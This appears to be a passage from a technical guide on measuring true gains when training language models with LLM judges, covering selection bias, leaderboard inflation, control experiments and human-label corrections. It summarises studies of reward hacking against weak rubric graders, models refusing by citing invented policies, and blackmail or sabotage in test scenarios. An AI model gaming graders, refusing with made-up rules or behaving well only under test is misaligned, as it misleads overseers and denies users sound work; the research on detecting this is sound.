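Here σ is the standard error of each score, and the limit holds only if the noise has no heavier tails than a normal distribution. I is the mutual information between the choice and the scores, which measures how strongly the choice depends on the scores' noise. Both I and the bias are zero if the developer chooses a model with one set of data and scores it with another, independent set. If the developer picks the highest-scoring of 20 equally good checkpoints, I is the natural logarithm of 20, or 3.0, and the limit is 2.45 points, not far above the actual bias of 1.87.

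Real differences between the checkpoints reduce the bias. If one is so much better that it wins 90% of the time, and the other 19 share the remaining 10%, the limit drops to 1.1 points. The choice then depends mostly on quality and would usually be the same with a new set of prompts.

The formula also shows why giving developers only short answers from an evaluator limits selection bias. One yes-or-no answer can carry at most 0.69 nats of information, so a choice that depends on the evaluator only through that answer has a bias of at most 1.18 standard errors. Ten such answers raise the limit to 3.7 standard errors. A full table of scores can reveal far more, and a developer who also reads the individual verdicts learns even more.

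The bound only covers random variation in the test sample. Its "true value" is the average score the evaluator would give over many fresh samples, which includes the evaluator's systematic errors.

### Making an evaluator last longer

The surest way to guard against lucky scores is to freeze the model before collecting the test data. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) requires this for its statistical guarantee for self-modifying agents, and the guarantee doesn't allow unlimited reuse of one sample.

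A stored test set that the developer or the model can read offers no such protection. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) proves this with a deliberately bad program for analysing studies. The program copies a trusted program's decision on every stored test case, so it passes whenever the trusted program would. In all other studies it reports an effect, whether or not there is one. If the data are continuous, so that a new study never exactly repeats a stored one, its false-alarm rate on new studies with no real effect is 100%.

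When fresh data cost too much, a developer can limit what the evaluator reveals. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, using a loop where a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model repeatedly modified a program that classifies types of forest cover. Each run had 200 rounds, with up to eight candidate modifications per round, and reused one evaluation set of 2,000 examples. When a candidate replaced the current program, the promotion counted as false if the new program was no better than the one it replaced on 50,000 examples that no method had used.

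Their method, REUSE, reveals to the model only which candidate was promoted, if any, so the model can adapt to those decisions but not to the scores behind them. REUSE then counts the sequences of decisions that could have led to the present round. With eight candidates per round and two promotions in the first ten rounds, there are 2,880 such sequences. As this number grows, REUSE requires stronger evidence for a promotion, which keeps the chance of even one false promotion in the whole run below a chosen level, such as 5%.

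| Rule for promoting a candidate | Promotions per run | False promotions in 30 runs | True improvement (points) | Overstatement on the reused set (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score wins | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 | 0.43 |
| Separate 5% significance test for each candidate | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 | 0.31 |
| 5% split equally over all 1,600 possible comparisons | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 | 0.21 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 | 0.05 |

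Nearly a fifth of the promotions under the simplest rule were false, yet its final program was as good as the one from REUSE, so most of the false promotions must have done little harm. The reused set overstated the improvement by 0.43 points, or about 6% of the true gain. This fell to 0.15 points with 10,000 examples. REUSE did far better than the equal split, probably because its threshold for promotion is lower in early rounds, when large improvements are easiest to find. The experiment covers a single task with exact labels, so it doesn't test the effect of a judge's systematic errors.

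Some evidence suggests that ordinary reuse of a test set does little damage. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) cites a study of more than a hundred competitions on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition site, which found little severe overfitting to leaderboards. One explanation is that developers mostly react to clear improvements on the best score so far. A mechanism called the Ladder enforces this by updating the leaderboard only when a submission beats the best score by a large enough margin. The test set then needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of submissions.

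Allouah and Duchi prove that this protection can fail when a benchmark reports several criteria, because a model can then be the best in many different ways. With enough criteria, the required test set grows with the square root of the number of submissions. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 then requires a test set ten times as large, whereas logarithmic growth would only double it.

Allouah and Duchi also attacked saved results from four language-model benchmarks by submitting thousands of random combinations of two models and using the feedback to build a final entry. When the leaderboard revealed only new records in the total score, the attacker's entry came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 49% of trials on average. When the leaderboard also showed results by task for every entry that no earlier one had beaten on all tasks, the figure was 95%. The attack used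 up to 32,768 submissions, and they leave open how often normal development runs into the problem. Still, asking a held-out judge for separate scores on accuracy, tone and safety every week makes it unreliable as an independent check sooner than asking for a single total.

The developer can also add randomness to the choice. With 20 equally good checkpoints, picking at random from the top five instead of always taking the top one lowers the expected bias from 1.87 points to 1.21. But in Russo and Zou's simulations, when real differences were of moderate size, random selection was less biased but also less likely to pick the options that were really better.

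Developers can also rotate judges, using a different one to choose among models at each stage. Each judge then influences fewer decisions, so a habit that only one judge scores highly is selected for less. Rotation doesn't correct errors that all the judges share.

### Private testing on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena shows how selection can affect scores even when developers don't control the evaluator. Visitors to the site vote between answers from two anonymous models, and the votes determine each model's rating. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* let companies test unreleased models and receive the results privately. The site then removed those models.

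Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, identified 27 private variants that Meta tested on the leaderboard before it released Llama 4. They argue that a company that tests many variants and publishes only the best gets an inflated rating. In their simulation, testing 20 variants raised the highest rating by about 50 points. They also entered two identical copies of one model, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

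The site's operator, now called Arena, replied that the simulation's result depends on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differ. Arena estimates that the boost is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. Arena also pointed out that the ratings of the two identical copies have overlapping margins of error, and argued that helping companies find their best model is good.

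The two estimates measure different things. Luck would produce an 11-point boost from 50 tests if each rating had a standard error of about 5 points. A 50-point boost from 20 variants requires a spread of about 27 points, and in the simulation part of that spread is real variation in how much voters like the variants. As Arena says, fresh votes remove the part of the boost that comes from luck. The rest remains, and it is inflation unless voters' tastes match what the model's users need, in which case it is a real improvement.

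The 17-point gap between the identical copies supports both sides. It is ordinary noise for ratings with margins of error of about ±20 points, but a company that published only the higher of two such ratings would gain about 6 points on average from that noise.

Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every result and limiting the number of private variants, for example to three at a time. Arena promised to mark a company's scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in if the company had tested more than ten models in parallel. Under its current policy, Arena (2026) labels pre-release scores as preliminary and requires the company to confirm in writing that the model it tested is the one it will release.

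### Training on cases like the test

Checkpoint selection inflates a score by a few points through luck. Training on examples that resemble the test can do more damage, because the test may stop measuring what it was meant to. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes such a case at Anthropic, Claude's developer. One of Anthropic's tests puts a model in fictional situations where it could reach its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of them.

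The researchers first generated thousands of similar situations and fine-tuned the model on responses that a language-model judge had accepted as well behaved. This ordinary filtering lowered the rate only to 15%, and filtering by a reward model's score worked even less well. The rate fell to about 3% when they also used special instructions to draw out more careful ethical reasoning and removed those instructions before training. A larger training set lowered it further, to about 1%.

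Training on these situations improved the model's behaviour in situations like those in the test, but it didn't reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of behaviour. The improvement on the test was therefore a poor guide to how the model behaved elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer.

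A different dataset, made up of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, did better. Training on 3 million tokens of it improved the model as much on the original test as training on 85 million tokens of test-like situations, and produced the best overall result on the audit. The developers needed the audit to choose between the two datasets because the original test showed no difference between them.

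### A simple allocation

These results suggest giving each grader one of three roles before training starts.

| Role | Which grader | What the developer may do with it | How to treat its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | The most accurate grader that is cheap enough to score the whole pool | Score every candidate in every round | As a check that training worked as intended |
| Development | A grader unrelated to the filter, with its own prompts | Choose checkpoints, settings and the number of rounds | As a sign of progress, reported with the number of models compared |
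| Final claim | The evaluator least related to the other two, often a human panel, with new prompts | Score the frozen model and its baseline once | As the estimate of the gain |

In the running example, judge A would filter the answers, a judge from another family would choose the checkpoint, and the human panel would rate only the chosen model and the original one. Neither the developer nor the model should see the final prompts before that final comparison.

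A developer with only two graders should use one to filter the training data and keep the other for the final evaluation, without a separate grader for development. The filter grader can choose the checkpoint, since its score is already no longer useful as evidence, or the developer can fix the number of training steps in advance. A developer with only one automatic grader should use it as the filter and base the final claim on a small set of human ratings.

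Reserving an evaluator also means accepting its result. If the developer changes the model because the final score was disappointing, that evaluator has become a development grader. The developer then needs new prompts to support the next claim, and also needs a new evaluator if the old one's individual verdicts guided the changes.

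## Testing whether a reported gain is real

Suppose a model is trained on judge A's picks, and its score from judge A rises by a point. Four tests can help the developer decide how much of that gain is real. The table lists them roughly in order of cost.

| Test | Extra work | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score the same outputs with two graders at every checkpoint | Grading only | When the filter grader's score stops following quality | Both graders may overrate the same new habit |
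| Compare with a random-sample model and an untrained model | Another training run and repeated evaluations | Gains that come from noise, or from training on any data in the pool | Neither control removes a grader's systematic errors |
| Cross two filters with two graders | A second filter and training run | A grader's preference for models trained on its own picks | It can't show which grader is right |
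| Inspect what the filter grader newly rewards | A strong reference panel and time to read answers | The particular errors the model has learned to trigger | The panel and its instructions may also be wrong |

Some of these tests use the second grader many times, and the developer will probably act on the results. The second grader should therefore be the development grader, not the evaluator reserved for the final claim.

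### Two graders on the same outputs

In the test that takes the fewest resources, the developer saves the model's answers to a fixed set of new prompts at every checkpoint and scores those same answers with both graders, because generating separate answers for each grader would add differences unrelated to the graders. If there is only one round of fine-tuning, the checkpoints can be the original model, a few points during training and the final model.

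Both scores contain the same true quality, which cancels when we subtract one from the other:

gap = filter grader's error − second grader's error

A change in the gap between the two graders' scores is more informative than the gap's size, because it means that training has changed the errors of at least one grader. The size means little, since a second grader that is one point stricter produces a one-point gap before training begins. Measuring the change is also fairly precise. If it varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the average over 400 prompts has a standard error of 0.075 points.

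*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on models trained by reinforcement learning with rubrics, which here are lists of criteria that a judge marks as met or not met. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward. Every 20 training steps, it and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, graded the same answers to 1,000 difficult health questions.

For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the scores from Claude and GPT-4o-mini both rose at first. Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. The gap grew from 29 points to 44. In a similar experiment with science questions, Claude's score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

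Yang and colleagues draw no conclusion from the size of the gap. A fixed bias in a judge shifts that judge's whole curve up or down by a constant, but it can't make the curve turn downward while the other rises.

A growing gap between the two graders' scores is weaker evidence that the model is exploiting the filter grader while both scores are still rising. If the second grader adds half a point for an improvement that earns a full point from the filter grader, the gap widens as the model gets better, even without exploitation. A drop in the second grader's score while the filter grader's score rises is stronger evidence, because a fixed difference in strictness or scale can't turn an improvement into a decline.

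The second grader's errors can also change during training, for example if it dislikes long answers and the model's answers get longer. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their curves can't rule this out, so they also examined individual verdicts and answers. In nearly all the disagreements, GPT-4o-mini accepted criteria that Claude rejected. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every answer to the science questions reached the length limit. These findings fit exploitation better than a change in Claude's errors.

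Parallel curves can also mislead, by making a false gain look real. If both graders overrate the same new habit, their errors grow together and the gap between their scores stays constant. This happened when models learned to refuse requests by citing invented policies.

None of this can be detected from the training reward. Yang and colleagues also trained models with a random half of each rubric's criteria left out of the reward at every step, so that no single trick raised the reward every time. In the science experiment, the average training reward between steps 400 and 600 was almost the same with this change (95.7%) as without it (94.8%). The average score Claude gave on the separate test questions was 57.4% with the change and 50.4% without it. Each condition had only one run, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

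The capture index summarises a pair of these curves in one number, but it compares only two checkpoints and can miss the point where quality peaked.

### A random sample as a control

Even if both graders report a gain, the filter may not have caused it. Fine-tuning on any answers from the pool can teach a model a cleaner format, or pass on the habits of a stronger model that wrote them. To find out what the filter contributed, the developer trains another model on a random sample of the same size from the same pool:

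total gain = effect of the pool + effect of the filter

The effect of the pool is the random-sample model's score minus the original model's. The effect of the filter is the filtered model's score minus the random-sample model's. If a second grader gives the original model 5.0, the random-sample model 5.3 and the filtered model 5.4, the filter accounts for only 0.1 of the 0.4-point gain.

The filtered training set and the random sample should differ only in how their examples were selected. If the filter keeps one answer per prompt, the random sample should too. If the filter tends to keep long answers, the filtered set will contain more text than a random sample with the same number of examples, so the developer should also compare their total lengths. When the filter also discards whole prompts, the developer can draw a second random sample from only the remaining prompts to separate the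 effect of selecting prompts from the effect of selecting answers.

In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) tested how a judge's scoring format affects filtering, using randomly selected training data as a control. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 15,406 answers to 4,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on different selections of those answers. For 300 new prompts, four other judges compared each model's answers with reference answers. The table shows how many percentage points higher the filtered models' win rates were than the random-sample models' when both were trained on answers to half of the 4,000 prompts.

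| Scoring format used by the filter | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Grok 4.20 | Olmo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 4.8 | 8.6 | 8.2 | 2.6 |
| 1 to 5 | 9.9 | 8.7 | 11.0 | 5.4 |
| 0 to 100 | 8.0 | 8.8 | 9.1 | 3.8 |

All these differences are statistically significant except Olmo's 2.6. The filter therefore helped according to judges from several companies, and the gains weren't consistently larger under DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is related to the filter, than under Gemini or Grok. Adjusting for length and formatting changed the differences by less than 2 points. The sizes of the differences aren't comparable across judges, because a judge that leaves more comparisons undecided pulls every win rate toward 50%. The experiment also didn't include the original model, so it shows that filtering beat random selection but not that either kind of training improved the model.

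Filters don't always beat a random-selection control. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) found that many published selection methods did worse than random selection when picking large datasets from large pools.

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) describe how controls changed their conclusions. To teach models to reason in Greek, they selected 15,607 training examples by a score for how well each one showed its reasoning. The selected examples worked no better than a random sample of the same size.

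They then repeated one training run with three random seeds, changing nothing else. Accuracy was 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, so the seed mattered more than any of the differences in data or method they had been interpreting. They calculate that, with this much variation, reliably detecting a 6.3-point effect would take about 11 runs per condition, and a 3.2-point effect about 40. Three runs estimate the variation only roughly, but they show that a single filtered run and a single random run could easily have come out in either order.

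For reinforcement learning, the equivalent control is a random reward. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one model with rewards for correct answers and another with random rewards. Rewarding correct answers cut the share of answers that ignored the requested format from 24% to 2.5%, while random rewards had almost no effect, so the improvement didn't come from extra training alone.

### An untrained model as a control

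A random-sample model controls for the effect of training. The developer also needs to check whether a gain appears without any training, by evaluating the original model twice in exactly the same way and treating the second evaluation as if it came from a trained model. Any gain from the first evaluation to the second is an artefact.

In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) evaluated the untrained Qwen3-8B twice on 60 problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, with 128 samples per problem. They used a common criterion for new ability, which counts a problem as newly solved if the original model never got it right and the trained model did so at least once. The model failed all 128 attempts at 25 problems in the first evaluation, then "newly solved" 7 of them (28%) in the second without any training.

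The model solved each of the seven exactly once in 128 attempts. A problem that a model solves once in 128 attempts on average has a 37% chance of going unsolved in one evaluation and a 63% chance of being solved in the next. The 25 problems were selected partly because of unlucky results, so some recovery was inevitable. This is regression to the mean, caused here by selection in the test rather than in the training data.

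Requiring two correct answers before counting a problem as newly solved removed all seven false gains, but Xu and colleagues found that this was luck. Each of their training experiments had begun with a fresh evaluation of the same untrained model, so they had 11 evaluations and could compare 110 ordered pairs. Across those pairs, the untrained model still "newly solved" 5.8% of its unsolved problems under the stricter rule. Four evaluations would not have been enough to estimate this rate reliably, and they recommend about nine.

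To solve this, they pooled all 11 evaluations of the untrained model, giving 1,408 attempts per problem, and tested each problem separately for a rise in the trained model's success rate. They also limited the expected share of false alarms among the rises they detected. When they held out each of the 11 evaluations in turn and tested it against the others, they detected no improvements.

They used this test to compare distillation from a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, with two kinds of self-training. One kept answers that matched the model's own majority vote, and the other, STaR, kept answers that matched the answer key. All the models trained on similar amounts of data from the same source. The last three columns give the number of problems with a detected improvement.

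| Training | Change in accuracy (points) | Of 10 problems never solved before | Of 12 solved 1 to 5 times in 1,408 attempts | Of the other 38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, three runs | +3.3, −1.5, +0.7 | 0, 1, 0 | 2, 0, 0 | 17, 3, 4 |
| STaR, one run | +1.8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Distillation, three runs | +13.0, +14.7, +15.8 | 3, 4, 2 | 7, 7, 6 | 26, 26, 25 |

Self-training mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve fairly often. Distillation improved results on 8 to 11 of the 22 problems that the original model solved rarely or never, compared with 0 to 2 for self-training. On the ten problems it had never solved, the difference between the methods could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't settle whether distillation taught the model to solve problems it previously couldn't. The training also lasted only three rounds and used one family of models.

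The untrained control also helps identify real losses. On 1,163 problems of medium difficulty, majority-vote training turned 88 solved problems into unsolved ones and STaR turned 106, while a matched comparison between evaluations of the untrained model typically showed 8. Average accuracy still rose by 5.6 points in the STaR run, so the average alone would have hidden the losses.

This control is still needed when the temperature is set to zero, so that the model always picks its most likely next word. When Xu and colleagues reran the untrained model this way on 200 problems, with one answer per problem, it failed 9 that it had solved before and solved 6 that it had failed. Most of these changes came from the way the server processed requests in batches.

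The same evaluation can treat models unequally. The distilled model picked up its teacher's long-winded style, and the share of its answers cut off by the 2,048-token limit rose from 16.5% to 65.3%. The grader marked those answers wrong, so the most effective method appeared to do the most damage. Developers should record answer lengths and how many answers reach the limit at every checkpoint.

Repeating the evaluation of an untrained model measures noise. This control can't reveal inflation from judge A's half-point bonus for headings, because the untrained model hasn't learned to use headings more often. *Phantom Gains* used answer keys, so a grader's preferences could have little effect on its scores.

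### Crossing two filters with two graders

A crossed design looks for that kind of inflation directly. The developer has judge A and judge B each filter the same pool, trains one model on each selection, and has both judges score both models. This gives four scores. Let S(i, j) be the score that judge j gives the model trained on judge i's picks. Then

own-filter bonus = ½ × [S(A, A) + S(B, B) − S(A, B) − S(B, A)]

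Statisticians call the quantity in brackets an interaction. Each model and each judge appears in it once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so differences in model quality and judge strictness cancel. The remainder is the extra credit each judge gives the model trained on that judge's picks, averaged over the two judges.

In this invented example, judge B is a point stricter than judge A.

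| Model | Score from judge A | Score from judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Trained on judge A's picks | 7.0 | 5.4 |
| Trained on judge B's picks | 6.6 | 5.8 |

The own-filter bonus is ½ × (7.0 + 5.8 − 5.4 − 6.6) = 0.4 points. Each judge scores the model trained on its own picks 0.4 points higher than the other model.

The four scores can't show which model is better. If judge A gives its own model a bonus of 0.6 and judge B gives its own a bonus of 0.2, the model trained on judge B's picks is better by 0.2. But if judge A gives no bonus and judge B gives 0.8, the model trained on judge A's picks is better by 0.4. Both cases would produce the same table. If neither judge penalises its own model, either model could be better by up to 0.4 points.

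An outside anchor, such as human ratings of both models, would show how large each judge's bonus is. If a human panel gave the models 6.4 and 6.6, judge A's bonus would be 0.6 and judge B's 0.2. An anchor is also needed to decide whether the bonus is an error. Judge A may reward accuracy and judge B clarity, and each filter may have produced a real improvement in the quality its judge scores.

An error that both judges share inflates all four scores and cancels out, so a bonus of zero doesn't prove that the judges are unbiased. The test is most useful when the judges share little error. The formula also assumes that a point is worth the same on both judges' scales. If one judge uses a narrower range of scores, the developer can divide each judge's scores by the standard deviation of that judge's scores on the original model's answers.

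Luck in the design's two training runs affects the bonus less than it affects an ordinary comparison. If one run happens to produce a better model, both judges should score it higher, and the difference cancels. Chance can still affect how strongly each model picks up a judge's preferred habits, so a small bonus from one pair of runs is weak evidence.

The translation experiment used a larger crossed design, with three filters and three metrics. Li and colleagues use the preference leakage score to apply the same idea to models that write training data.

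Studies of whether judges prefer their own writing also have to separate bias from quality. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 gave their own work high scores, but the other judges also scored that work highly, so some of the apparent bias reflected quality. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) addresses this by comparing how different judges rank the same medical answer. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher out of eight than the other judges did.

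That comparison uses the other judges as the standard, so it assumes they are right on average. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) instead compares each judge's scores with trusted reference judgments. *Play Favorites* (2025) uses human scores and warns that simply replacing them with scores from other language models would make the argument circular.

The result of a crossed design also applies only to the judges tested. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* found no significant average preference among its ten judges for their own work when it allowed the bias to differ between judges, but the individual judges varied widely. A developer can't assume that a bonus measured with judges A and B will hold for a third judge.

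### What the grader newly rewards

Examining the individual judgments behind a higher score is the test that takes the most work. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, using rubrics as the reward. They ran each experiment with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and again with a strong one, gpt-oss-120b. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same rubrics to the same answers but never supplied a reward.

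Every 25 steps, they listed the criteria that the training grader now accepted but had rejected at the previous checkpoint. They then calculated

exploitation rate = weight of newly accepted criteria that all three panel judges reject / weight of all newly accepted criteria

Weight here means a criterion's importance in the rubric. Looking only at newly accepted criteria leaves out credit the model was already receiving, so it focuses on what training just changed.

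| Training grader | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak grader, the panel unanimously rejected about two thirds of the newly credited criteria. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind of error were almost the same. Both graders gave credit when an answer met only part of a requirement, implied something without stating it, or only mentioned the right general topic.

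Random variation between answers could also raise the exploitation rate, which would be less worrying. A model writes a new answer at each checkpoint, so some criteria flip from rejected to accepted by chance. As real improvement slows, these flips make up more of the newly accepted criteria, and many of them may be grader errors. Calculating the rate for two evaluations of an untrained model, as in *Phantom Gains*, would show how high it is without any learning.

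The panel can also be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the graders with experts' verdicts on about 3,200 criteria in each field, using a measure that weights passes and failures equally. The panel's members scored 79 to 81 out of 100, GPT-4o-mini scored 75 to 76, and gpt-oss-120b scored 80. Since gpt-oss-120b matched the experts about as well as the panel's members did, some of the 15% to 21% that the panel rejected may have been the panel's mistakes. The answers in this comparison came from older GPT-4 models, so it doesn't measure how accurately the panel grades models that have learned to exploit a grader.

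Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical models on HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. The original model scored 0.214. The model trained with the weak grader peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The model trained with the strong grader reached 0.319 at step 350 and scored 0.316 at step 450. These scores support the panel's results, although GPT-4.1 and both training graders come from OpenAI.

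Even the model trained with the weak grader had improved by these measures, but all of these scores came from judges using a rubric. When Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare answers without the rubrics, the result reversed. The judges preferred the medical model trained with the strong grader on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. The table shows the average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

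| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics partly explain the misleading gain. About 90% of their weight went to things an answer should contain and only 9% to things it should avoid, such as false statements. The trained model's answers were nearly three times as long and contained more incorrect claims. The training grader could apply such a rubric perfectly and still reward a worse answer, so a better grader with the same rubric would report the same gain.

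However, the prompt for the judges without rubrics asked them to rate conciseness and pay special attention to factual errors, which counts against long answers. The reversal was much milder on HealthBench questions, where the rubrics give more weight to avoiding faults. Without people's ratings of the two models, we can't say how much worse the trained model really was, but a decline in the factual correctness of medical answers is hard to dismiss as a matter of taste.

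Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, found the same reversal with the same starting model and medical data. The model trained with an ordinary rubric reward won 10.6% of comparisons with the starting model. A model trained with an added reward for including only necessary and correct statements won 68.0% and covered the rubric similarly well. This supports the explanation that the rubric had left something out. The evidence isn't fully independent, because Ryu and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as the judge with the same instructions as Mahmoud and colleagues, and the added reward targets qualities that those instructions mention.

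A developer who filters with judge A can run a simpler version of this test. Judge A scores the original and trained models' answers to the same prompts, and the developer reads the pairs where the score rose most, alongside the second grader's scores. Choosing the largest rises also selects for random errors that happen to raise the gain, so these pairs are useful for finding a pattern but not for estimating how common it is. If the pattern is headings that add nothing, the developer can count them in a random sample of answers from both models, then remove them and have judge A score the text again. The drop in score is judge A's bonus for headings, and the developer can combine it with the counts to calculate how much the headings inflate the gain.

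## Estimating the true gain with a limited number of human labels

Another grader can show that a gain is inflated, but measuring by how much requires a better estimate of true quality, usually from human judgments. A few hundred human labels can correct a judge's scores on thousands of outputs, if the labels come from the right outputs.

### The basic correction

The judge's average over thousands of outputs is precise but biased. The human average over a few hundred is noisy but, if we take human judgment as the standard, unbiased. The correction measures the judge's bias on the outputs that people have also labelled, then removes it from the large average:

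corrected average = judge's average on many outputs + average of (human − judge) on the labelled outputs

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) built a general method on this idea. For averages, it is the same as the difference estimator, which survey statisticians already used. It requires no assumptions about the judge's errors, but the labelled outputs and the large set must be random samples from the same source.

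Suppose a judge compares a trained model's answers with the original model's on 5,000 prompts and prefers the trained model 62% of the time. The developer draws another 300 prompts in the same way and has both people and the judge compare the answers. People prefer the trained model in 54% of these comparisons and the judge in 61%, so the corrected win rate is 62 + (54 − 61) = 55%. This is one point above the human figure because the judge's preference for the trained model was one point lower on the 300 prompts than on the 5,000, which suggests that the smaller sample happened to be slightly less favorable to the trained model.

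The 95% confidence interval around the corrected rate is

±1.96 × √(var(judge − human)/n + var(judge)/N)

with n = 300 labelled comparisons and N = 5,000 others. For verdicts of 0 or 1, var(judge − human) is the rate of disagreement minus the square of the average difference. If people and the judge disagree on 25% of comparisons, the variance is 0.25 − 0.07² = 0.245 and the interval is ±5.8 points. The 300 human labels alone would give ±5.6 points, so the judge's 5,000 verdicts have added nothing. If they disagree on only 10%, the interval shrinks to ±3.7 points, and the developer can conclude that people prefer the trained model.

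*PPI++* (2023) can keep a poor judge from widening the interval. It multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight, chosen from the data, that falls toward zero as the judge gets worse. The table also includes an older correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which uses the judge's error rates on right and wrong answers.

| Method | 25% disagreement | 10% disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 54.0% ± 5.6 | 54.0% ± 5.6 |
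| Basic correction | 55.0% ± 5.8 | 55.0% ± 3.7 |
| Correction with a tuned weight | 54.5% ± 4.9 | 54.8% ± 3.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 56.1% ± 10.2 | 55.3% ± 4.5 |

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the basic correction is more precise than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. For yes-or-no labels, it also shows that no method can beat the tuned version without further assumptions.

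With the tuned weight, the 300 labels are worth about 390 at 25% disagreement and 770 at 10%. An increase as large as the second is rare in practice. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that when a judge is no more accurate at a task than the model it evaluates, no unbiased correction can make the labels worth more than twice their number. In the paper's experiments, larger increases than that appeared only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

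The same correction works for scores. For each labelled prompt, the developer subtracts the original model's score from the trained model's, once with human ratings and once with the judge's. In the running example, the gain is 1.0 points by judge A's scores and 0.4 by the human panel's, so the correction is −0.6 points, the negative of the inflation.

### Why error rates measured on the original model do not transfer

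Developers often measure the judge's error rates once, on a labeled sample of the original model's outputs, and use those rates to correct every later model's score. This saves money, but it fails when the judge has filtered the training data, because the trained model has learned from outputs that passed partly due to the judge's errors.

Rogan–Gladen uses two rates. Sensitivity is the share of correct outputs that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong outputs that it rejects. The corrected accuracy is

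(judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example below, the judge accepts 90% of correct answers from either model. It accepts 20% of the original model's wrong answers but 50% of the trained model's, because training has increased the share of errors that the judge misses.

| | Original model | Trained model | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 50% | 60% | 10 |
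| Judge's pass rate | 55% | 74% | 19 |
| Rogan–Gladen, with the original model's error rates | 50% | 77% | 27 |
| Basic correction, with labels from the original model only | 50% | 69% | 19 |
| Basic correction, with labels from each model | 50% | 60% | 10 |

The Rogan–Gladen correction inflates the gain further because it counts the extra passes as correct answers and then divides by 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7. The basic correction, with human labels only on the original model's answers, subtracts the same 5 points from both pass rates, so the reported gain doesn't change. Recovering the true gain requires human labels on answers from both models.

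Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the size of the error for Rogan–Gladen. If a is the new model's true accuracy, then with large samples

bias = (a × change in sensitivity − (1 − a) × change in specificity) / (old sensitivity + old specificity − 1)

In the example, sensitivity stays the same and specificity falls by 0.3, so the bias is 0.4 × 0.3 / 0.7, or 17 points. If the judge had been weaker to begin with, the denominator would be smaller and the bias larger.

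Researchers disagree about whether error rates can be reused. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend Rogan–Gladen because, unlike the basic correction, it remains valid when the share of correct answers differs between the new outputs and the labelled ones. They are right if the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay constant, which they consider plausible when the judge and its prompt don't change. But filtering and fine-tuning can change which wrong answers the judge scores, and therefore its specificity.

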